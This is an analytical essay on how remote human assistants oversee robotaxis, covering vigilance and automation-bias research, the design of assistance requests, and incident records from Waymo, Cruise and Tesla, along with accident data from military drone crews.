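Remote assistants who work by request lack context. Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote assistant has no equivalent period of observation. A live picture doesn't show whether the car has waited behind a van for two minutes or the van stopped a moment ago.

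Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and her colleagues propose a compromise in which remote staff get more information and watch more closely, so that they can anticipate problems. They have not yet tested it, according to NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*. It could give staff back the context they lack when they only respond to requests, but it would also bring back some of the boredom they avoid by working that way.

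### Several vehicles and long shifts

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell measured how many vehicles one person can watch. Earlier estimates ranged from two to twelve, partly because researchers mixed watching vehicles with helping them. Bogg and Birrell had 24 participants only watch simulated vehicles and decide which ones to hand over to another operator. The participants monitored three, five, seven or nine vehicles for 15 minutes at a time.

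Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. According to the abstract, people could cope with temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance. However, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* (Rogerson, 2025) reports that performance dropped considerably at nine, and gives an average response time of 13 seconds. Feng cites research in which people monitored two vehicles very well but did significantly worse with four, so the limit depends on the task and on how much help the screen gives.

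Participants who oversaw only three vehicles often called for help that a vehicle did not need. Based on research on vigilance, we would expect underworked people like these to miss problems instead. The difference may be due to the trials lasting only fifteen minutes, which is long enough for people to become restless but perhaps not for them to stop paying attention.

If each person watched five to seven vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need roughly 430 to 600 people on duty when every car was on the road. Waymo had about 70 on duty. To monitor every car continuously, a company would need several times as many staff. It could instead monitor cars only in certain situations, such as near schools at the end of the school day.

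Remote assistants in most companies switch between vehicles rather than watching several at once. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed in 1995 that people are slower and make more errors just after they switch between simple tasks, even when they know the switch is coming. A remote assistant also switches street, city and sometimes traffic rules, and no experiment on remote assistance has isolated the effect of those changes. In *Introducing ROADS*, participants dealt with up to four simultaneous requests at roadworks. They preferred a method of guiding the car called path planning and resolved the fewest requests with another, trajectory guidance, so the guidance method affects how well people handle a queue of requests.

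Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human‑centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, tested 34 people with the professional background that German law requires for remote assistance. While helping one vehicle, participants also did a memory exercise to simulate the load of helping others. They still understood the scenes well enough and resolved them quickly. But they had trained extensively and repeated a small set of routine tasks, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

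There is much less evidence on shifts and breaks. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. This supports frequent breaks for staff who monitor continuously, and suggests that May Mobility's 10 minutes off for every 75 worked may be too little for them. The finding is weaker evidence about staff who answer a steady stream of requests, because each request gives them something new to do.

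Schrank and Kaas's sessions at the simulated junction lasted up to two hours, and Bogg and Birrell's experiment involved an hour of monitoring in total, so neither covers a full shift. Companies could find out how much fatigue matters by comparing error rates in the first and last hours of real shifts. They would have to allow for the time of day, because the requests change during a shift as well as the operator's level of fatigue.

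### Accepting the machine's proposal

At Motional, the vehicle sends a remote assistant a plan to approve or replace. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A remote assistant makes the first kind of error by approving a path through wet concrete. In the second kind, the assistant correctly answers the vehicle's query about whether a lane is open, but misses a child beside the front wheel whom the vehicle has not detected either.

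Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts too, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a more hopeful picture of recent experiments with AI advice. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on their own kind of work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Where studies did find bias in experts doing familiar work, the effect was much weaker.

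The two reviews are compatible. Experts with a stake in the outcome probably check more, but not always enough. Remote assistants are experts in a sense, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. But they also do the same task many times a day and are measured on how long they take, which makes them a little like the online workers. Which influence is stronger would depend on how the company runs the job.

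The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. If a remote assistant can approve a path with one click but has to draw a new one to reject it, approval becomes the easy default. The large sample and random assignment make this good evidence, though labelling data is a calmer task than assisting a car.

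The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In 1975, Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed people a film of a car accident and then asked about details that had not appeared in it. Of those asked about "the" broken headlight, 15 per cent said they had seen it, compared with 7 per cent of those asked about "a" broken headlight. They were answering from memory, whereas a remote assistant can check a live picture. Even so, a prompt such as "Confirm the lane is clear" invites agreement more than "Is anything in the lane?" does.

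Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that people largely followed the vehicle's messages. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a message requested help and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. This compliance would be desirable if the vehicle detected its own state correctly, but dangerous if it did not.

The same experiment tested a coloured border that turned amber ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary. When Bogg and Birrell withheld the signal, participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The amber border had apparently reassured participants and so reduced both useful and needless interventions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the signal was withheld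 in only four events per participant, and each was the last event for its vehicle.

Participants also grew impatient, and were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83. Stops for passengers to get in or out accounted for 54 per cent of the needless interventions. Participants could not see inside the vehicle, and one said a deliberate stop began to look like a fault as time passed without news. A simple message that a passenger was still boarding might have prevented many of these interventions, although participants found too many messages distracting, according to Coventry University.

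Time pressure has less predictable effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. One plausible reason is that reading advice and checking it both take time, so someone in a hurry may skip either. A remote assistant already has the proposal on the screen and can approve it quickly, so time pressure seems more likely to increase acceptance, though this is an untested guess.

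A high rate of correct proposals may be the most serious difficulty, because the company is trying to achieve it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

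In the illustrative fleet of 2,000 cars with 70 assistants on duty, each assistant would answer about 57 requests an hour. If every request came with a proposal and one proposal in 1,000 was wrong, an assistant would see a wrong one about every 17 or 18 hours of work. After hours of correct proposals, the assistant reasonably comes to expect the next one to be correct. Better software would make wrong proposals rarer but could also make people worse at catching those that remain. The number people miss would probably still fall, but by a smaller percentage than the number of wrong proposals.

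None of these experiments measures how many wrong driving proposals a remote assistant approves. In one of Schrank and Walocha's scenarios, a vehicle needs clearance because buildings reflected in a puddle look like an obstacle. Approving its plan is the right answer, so someone who approved everything without looking would pass. Researchers could borrow the design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which participants have 7 or 10 seconds to identify partly hidden aircraft, with advice that may be right or wrong and is given with high or low confidence. Street scenes could replace the aircraft, and most of the advice would need to be right, as it presumably is in a remote assistant's job.

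### Designing a better request

Asking assistants to describe what they see before they see the software's proposal should reduce automation bias, since they would have to look first, but the evidence for this is indirect. It would not remove the bias, because people can still abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice, which is one way studies such as *Stuck on Suggestions* measure automation bias. A short list of neutral options is more practical than free descriptions, which would be slow to write and hard for a vehicle to use. For the question in Austin about a school bus's signals, the options could have been "flashing", "off" and "cannot see".

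That last option is a form of "unsure", and Mutzenich's results give some reason to offer it. Her participants often knew that they were unsure, but a yes-or-no question gives people no way to report this. She also cites a study in which overconfident fighter pilots performed worse on simulated missions. Nobody appears to have tested an "unsure" button with remote assistants. Pressing it would have to lead to something safe, such as a second assistant's opinion or a longer wait, and the handling-time target would have to avoid penalising people for using it. Assistants would soon learn to guess if managers treated each use as a failure.

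A replay of the last few seconds would restore some context, and Reisinger's results suggest it could help in complex scenes. His participants watched events lead up to the moment when they had to act, as an assistant watching a replay would, but they then drove the vehicle. A five-second replay would also delay the answer by five seconds. Companies could avoid most of that delay by playing the replay at double speed beside the live picture, or by offering it only when the assistant asks. A rear-view inset lowered scores in Mutzenich's experiment, which is a reason to test replays before adding them to every screen.

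The evidence for planted test cases is better, though it comes from other kinds of work. The company would mix recorded scenes paired with wrong proposals into the normal stream of requests, keep the answers from reaching any vehicle, and tell the assistant afterwards whether each answer was right. At airports, software already inserts false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags that security staff check. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people caught more rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Mackworth's participants also kept up their performance when he told them how they were doing.

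If one request in 50 were a test, an assistant in the illustrative fleet would get about nine tests in an eight-hour shift. They would add about 2 per cent to the workload, not counting time for feedback. Assistants would probably also reject more correct proposals, so some cars would wait longer. The tests would have to look like real requests, because assistants who can recognise a test will check it carefully and approve the rest.

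## What accident and incident investigations found

No robotaxi company has published results from planted tests, so the public mostly learns of a remote worker's mistake when a camera happens to record its effects or an official or a crowd happens to see them. Records of a few such events now show what the vehicle did, what the remote person saw and answered, and how the company explained it afterwards. These accounts vary in strength. The federal investigators' findings are preliminary, and Tesla's accounts are a few sentences it wrote about its own crashes. Only a 2023 accident involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, led to a full report, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise.

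### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and remain stopped. It was light and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction. The NTSB examined video from the scene and found that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In total,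 six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

The NTSB has not yet published what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked at it, or why the assistant answered as they did. Several explanations fit the facts. Three cars had just driven between the Waymo car and the bus and could have hidden part of the bus. A still image or choppy video can catch a strobing lamp between flashes, when it is dark. The assistant may also have seen other drivers going past and concluded that the bus was not loading. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives the same order of events but does not state that the cars prompted the question.

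The wording of the question probably didn't help, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions would have made the assistant check for each thing and shown reviewers which one the assistant got wrong. Automation bias, at least in the sense of approving a machine's proposal too readily, is a poor explanation, because the car had stopped and the human's answer overrode that.

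Waymo made its main public statement on the school bus cases in January, before the NTSB disclosed the remote assistant's answer. Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

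### Why the car did not catch the mistake

In Austin, Waymo's vehicle-side check did not prevent the error, and it probably could not have. The car had sent a query about the bus's signals, so it presumably had no firm estimate of its own to compare with the answer.

The problem applies well beyond school buses. Vehicles request help mostly when their evidence is weak, so the check will work worst on the requests where the human answer matters most. A company that reported an average success rate across all requests would make the check look better than it is.

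A car need not treat an answer as final, though. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and assistants get such questions wrong one time in 100. Both numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after the assistant answers "No" is:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3 per cent

An 8.3 per cent chance is far too high for a car to drive past a bus full of children. If the software had started at 50 per cent, the same "No" would have brought the chance down to 1 per cent. A second "No" from another assistant would cut the 8.3 per cent to about 0.1 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same poor picture will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. Waymo has not disclosed how its software weighs an assistant's answer against its own estimate.

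The software could also require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "No" can send the car past children who are crossing the road and a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait briefly. It would make sense for the software to act on a single "Yes" but, after a "No", to get a second opinion or wait for the bus to leave. Either rule would slow traffic a little and add to the assistants' workload.

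Waymo had pointed out in its recall report, filed a month earlier, that a car's sensors still detect people while it passes a school bus. This may well prevent a collision with a child in plain view. But drivers have to stop for school buses largely because a child hidden behind the bus may run out, and sensors cannot detect a hidden child either.

### Where the assistant sat

The remote assistant worked in Michigan, so this case does not support the suspicion that overseas staff were to blame. It also gives little support to the theory that a slow connection was responsible, because the Waymo car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. Markey's office raised the possibility of an outdated picture, but a picture several seconds old should have shown the same active signals.

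The assistant presumably also held a US driving licence, since Waymo requires a local one. One mistake in Michigan does not show that licences are useless or that Waymo's Philippine staff are equally good. A fair comparison would need error rates from both countries for the same types of request.

### The software fault behind the earlier cases

Most of the publicity about Waymo and school buses concerned a different failure, and no remote assistant is known to have played a part in it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a feature meant to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved off while the stop arm was still out. Waymo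 knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November.

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then steered round its front, near children getting off, and continued along its other side. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report about the incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December.

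The Austin school district had meanwhile asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had complied and noted that the district had documented 19 incidents. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

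The January car stopped, stayed where it was and sent a question to a remote assistant, so at least at first it behaved as the repaired software was supposed to. The November release also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe. If one of them made the cars send questions about buses more often, the release would have moved some of the risk from the software to the assistants. That is a guess, but investigators could test it by comparing how many such questions the cars sent before and after the release.

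More violations followed, and the NTSB added a case from 25 March to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

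NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents. The causes matter for judging the remote staff because the public record connects only one of these incidents to an assistant's answer. Others may have involved wrong answers too, or the software may have started moving without asking anyone. The NTSB has not issued a final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected one to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation in January.

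### The San Francisco power cut

One answer was wrong in Austin, but during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 the answers came too late, so the system would have failed even if they had all been right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day but also sent a concentrated burst of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller outages, and according to the company, it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

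The following order of events combines Waymo's January filing with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from the police, the fire department and the emergency call centre. One detail comes from a message on the mayor's phone, reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

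| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | First traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic; they have to move it so that other crews can get in | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own sites have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services | SFMTA |
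| About 5 p.m. | Cars' requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume | Waymo |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car; it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5.46 p.m. | The mayor sends Waymo a text message about a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
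| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

Waymo and the city agree that the help system was overloaded in the evening, but they disagree about the afternoon. Waymo stated that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The backlog explains the evening fairly well, but firefighters had to move a car more than two hours before the surge in requests, so it cannot explain everything that went wrong that day.

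Police officers, firefighters and dispatchers call a Waymo hotline to have a car moved. This hotline is separate from the service that answers requests from the cars. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls. In the best-known call of the evening, a city employee spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, which was a third of the total time. The other 30 calls averaged less than three and a half minutes each, but this does not show that help came quickly, since some callers may have given up.

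According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. If the two services share workers or the people who supervise them, the company becomes hardest to reach when its cars are most in the way. Staffing calculations based only on the cars' requests would not account for this.

Waymo had six months' warning that its hotline could fail in an emergency. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

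Suspending the service did not clear the streets of cars. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said at the hearing on 2 March that the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders could reach their destinations. Most stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, but people had to retrieve 63 manually. Waymo knew of two that emergency crews had moved, while the city counted at least four. Stopped cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

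Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to decide which car should move first. An assistant who handles a request from one car and then moves on to another, perhaps in a different city, cannot easily tell which car that is. A person who could see all the stopped cars on one map might have cleared more of them than several extra assistants working through the queue.

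The damage is hard to measure. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy to record many others. It also says it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency operators received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, but the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

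Some official accounts have since overstated the number of stalled cars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of a bill that is partly a response to that night, refers to "thousands" of stalled Waymo robotaxis. Waymo counted 1,593 stops by 829 cars.

At the March hearing, Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a way to put urgent problems first. But it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote operator backs up, or when it would have more capacity. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Cooper how he could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. The number of operators mattered more than their location, because the same number of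 people working at the same speed in Michigan would have faced the same queue.

### Two pedestrians

The oldest and most serious case on record involving remote staff happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The sensors briefly detected her legs under the car, but the software did not identify or track them.

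Cruise's remote staff worked round the clock in Scottsdale, Arizona, each with three screens. According to Fortune (2024), the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video of the collision reached them. The investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. According to notes of an interview Cruise conducted, described in the law firm's report and quoted by The Autopian, one assistant saw "ped flung onto hood of AV" and remembered seeing and hearing the bumps, while another saw that the car was already pulling over.

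Blaming either assistant for the dragging would be unfair, because the software acted within seconds without waiting for a person to look. Even an experienced assistant with a perfect connection and a control for stopping the car would have had very little time to understand the scene and use it. The useful change would have been to keep the car still after it hit a person until someone had checked underneath or around it.

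By the day after the accident, some Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but they did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the accident to regulators. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and alleged that the company had not disclosed the dragging. According to Luu's summary of the law firm's report, Cruise's staff maintained that they had played the full video, but internet problems may have interrupted it in all but one of the meetings.

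Remote assistants may be the only people at a company who watched an accident as it happened. Their evidence is easy to lose if nobody records what was on their screens or interviews them the same day. The record should include the video they received, with its delays and gaps, because the better footage stored in the car can make a reasonable answer look careless.

The scandal led to the release of one of the few public figures on how often robotaxis need help. The following month, Cruise confirmed the rate that Musicant and colleagues cite, about one request every four to five miles. The company was already in serious trouble when it gave the number, and no competitor has released a comparable figure.

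The second pedestrian was a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is also preliminary, describes the collision. At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, she got out of a car in a queue near her school and quickly crossed the road between that car and the large vehicle ahead. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

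The Waymo car stayed in its lane after the collision until a remote assistant in Novi had called the emergency services. The assistant later directed it to the kerb, where it remained until the police came. The assistant's role compares well with what happened at Cruise. No remote assistant could have prevented the collision, because a car at 17 miles per hour covers about 7.6 metres a second and an ordinary exchange at Waymo takes several seconds. The NTSB does not explain whether the software had to wait for a human or would have moved the car by itself in other circumstances.

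Remote staff also have trouble when a rider does not respond. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home late at night and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. A taxi driver could have woken him by tapping him on the shoulder. On camera, a sleeping passenger can look much like an unconscious one, so calling an ambulance is defensible even though it will often waste a crew's time.

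### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote driver was in control, each time after taking over a car that was stuck or needed help. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not go forward, and the safety monitor on board requested support. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, also in Austin, a remote driver took over after a monitor asked for help with navigation, and drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In May, a remote driver was getting a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

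Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that Tesla described the stump as hidden and that nobody was injured in Houston. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the two Austin cars carried no passengers and that each had a safety monitor behind the wheel. Neither monitor prevented the crash. The monitors may have assumed that the remote driver had seen the obstacle, or may have had too little time to react.

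All three speeds were below Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour for remote driving. The limit probably kept the crashes minor, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A car at 9 miles per hour hits a barricade with about an eleventh of the energy it would have at 30. Tesla's short descriptions do not include the connection delay or what the remote driver could see. Experiments on remote driving suggest that the fence and the barricade could have been hard to judge on a flat screen. A driver sitting in the car might also have hit the stump, which was in long grass.

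Both Austin crashes had already happened when Steakley replied to Markey on 26 March 2026 and did not answer his question about crashes. Tesla had reported the crashes to NHTSA but asked the agency to keep the descriptions confidential. The public could not read the descriptions until May, when Tesla stopped redacting them.

The Houston crash was also the first that Tesla formally recorded as involving a remote driver. In the two Austin cases, the remote driver's involvement appeared only in the written descriptions. Counting such crashes by category in the federal data would therefore have given one instead of three. NHTSA could fix this by requiring companies to record, for every crash, whether a remote person was driving or had given advice shortly beforehand, and what the advice was.

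### Errors without a total

The three crashes in Tesla's reports that involved remote drivers show that these drivers can hit fixed objects at walking or jogging pace, but not how often this happens. Electrek finds it notable that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but this would be true of any company because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Three crashes would be a terrible record for 30 interventions but quite a good one for 30,000, and Tesla has not disclosed the total.

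The same gap affects the Austin case. When an assistant correctly confirms that a school bus has active signals, the car waits. The stop-arm cameras on the city's buses record vehicles that fail to stop, so they would not capture the correct answer. Koopman points out that Austin produced so many reports mainly because its buses have these cameras. In Atlanta, reports depend on a bystander noticing the car. A low count in another city may mean that the cars behave better there or that nobody recorded the violations.

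The cameras also catch human drivers, which allows a rough comparison. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary cars. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Peña claims that the company is safer around school buses. They could both be right, since a car could break the law more often and still be better at avoiding children. Neither statement measures the remote assistants' performance, because the public record does not show how many violations followed an assistant's answer.

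A few cases can expose faults that averages hide. One wrong answer showed that the vehicle-side check can fail, and one evening showed that requests from hundreds of cars can overwhelm a system that normally responds promptly. To estimate how often assistants make mistakes, outsiders would also need data on ordinary requests. For school buses, Waymo could start by counting the requests its cars have sent about the signals and comparing a random sample of the answers with the stored video. If one in every 100 answers were a wrong "No", Waymo would have good reason to stop letting its cars act on a single answer. A rate of one in 100,000 would suggest that the assistant in Novi made a rare mistake.

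## What the record of drone crews shows

Drone crews have the longest documented record of any remote overseers. The US Navy's accident list for its Pioneer drone begins in 1986, and the armed forces have since trained thousands of people to operate aircraft from the ground. Crews who steer the aircraft directly are closer to remote drivers than to remote assistants. But some drones take off, fly and land on their own, and crews who only give them commands are closer to remote assistants.

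### How many crashes have a human cause

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, gathered military accident records for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He first sorted the accidents by whether the crew, the maintenance staff or the aircraft had failed, and an accident could fall into more than one group. He then sorted the crew-related accidents by the type of problem, such as a poor display or a skipped step in a procedure.

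| Aircraft | How it lands | Accidents | With a crew-related cause | Landing problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By hand, from beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | 7 pilot errors |
| Pioneer | By hand, within sight of the pilot | 239 | 68 (28%) | 46 pilot errors |
| Predator | By hand, through a camera | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 pilot error |
| Shadow | Automatically | 24 | 5 (21%) | 6 failures of the landing system |
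| Global Hawk | Automatically | 3 | 1 (33%) | None at touchdown; 1 accident while taxiing |

Some of these differences come from how the services reported accidents. The Navy gave only a brief description of each Pioneer mishap, while the Air Force released summaries of only its most serious accidents. Williams also relied partly on his own judgement. With only 12 Predator accidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 90 per cent.

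According to *No robot in the loop here* (2009), a Pentagon spokesman later gave a much lower figure for the Predator, attributing 36 per cent of 65 losses to human error and many of those to "ground station problems". It is often unclear whether to blame the pilot or the console. Williams describes a Predator keyboard on which a key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. Switching off the autopilot took four menus and about seven seconds. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. Calling these pilot errors is accurate but not very useful, because the next pilot will have to use the same keyboard. The two-part question about the school bus in Austin is a similar case.

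Later studies mostly use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: the operator's unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation. In the best-known early one, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) found human factors in 60.2 per cent of 221 US military mishaps, a figure that DRONELIFE (2026) still quotes. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) applied the system to 77 accidents involving medium or large drones over the 12 years to 2024, and found a human factor in 42 (55 per cent). Many of those 42 involved poor decisions, which were associated with the technology and the operator's state of mind.

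Grindley and colleagues used reports from nine accident investigation bodies and found causes at every level. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) examined 290 Australian reports and found that human factors were a leading cause in 100, none of which it traced to supervision or the organisation. But investigators had looked into only 10 of the 290 cases, and the rest were pilots' own reports. A pilot who writes a few lines about a crash probably won't mention that a manager had cut the training budget, and may not know about it. A robotaxi company that reviews only its assistants' answers will likewise find mostly assistants' mistakes.

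These percentages don't measure how good the crews are, because the human share of accidents also depends on how often the machines fail. In the early days of powered flight, mechanical faults caused about 80 per cent of accidents. As aircraft became more reliable, people came to account for 60 to 80 per cent, although flying had become much safer. If robotaxi software improves faster than the remote assistants do, their answers could likewise contribute to a larger share of incidents even as the total number falls.

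Current military accident counts are also hard to interpret, because without flying hours they don't show much about risk. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports 87 serious Air Force drone accidents in a decade and an increase from three in 2018 to seven in 2024. But the yearly counts from 2018 onwards add up to only about half of the 87, so the earlier years probably had more accidents per year.

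### Aircraft that land themselves

Pilots of the Hunter and Pioneer drones stood within sight of the aircraft and landed it with a control box like those used for model planes. When the aircraft flew towards them, the left and right controls were reversed from their point of view. Landing errors made up nearly half of the Hunter's crew-related accidents and two-thirds of the Pioneer's.

The Shadow lands itself, so its crews made no landing errors. But its landing system failed in 6 of its 24 accidents (25 per cent), while pilots' landing errors contributed to 22 per cent of the Hunter's accidents. Automation changed what went wrong at landing, but landing problems made up no smaller a share of accidents. The Shadow may still have landed more safely per flight, but Williams could not calculate that rate from accident counts alone.

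Predator pilots sat in a ground station and saw ahead through a camera with a 30-degree field of view. Crews need a direct radio link to manually land the Predator's successor, the Reaper, because the satellite link is too slow, according to Creech Air Force Base's *SLR*. The Air Force therefore kept separate crews at airfields near the fighting. The Reaper can now take off and land by itself, FlightGlobal reports, and crews can supervise this by satellite. They must still ensure the flight is safe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The Air Force thus dealt with the delay by giving the time-critical task to the aircraft, and robotaxi companies justify remote assistance by saying their vehicles do the same kind of task themselves.

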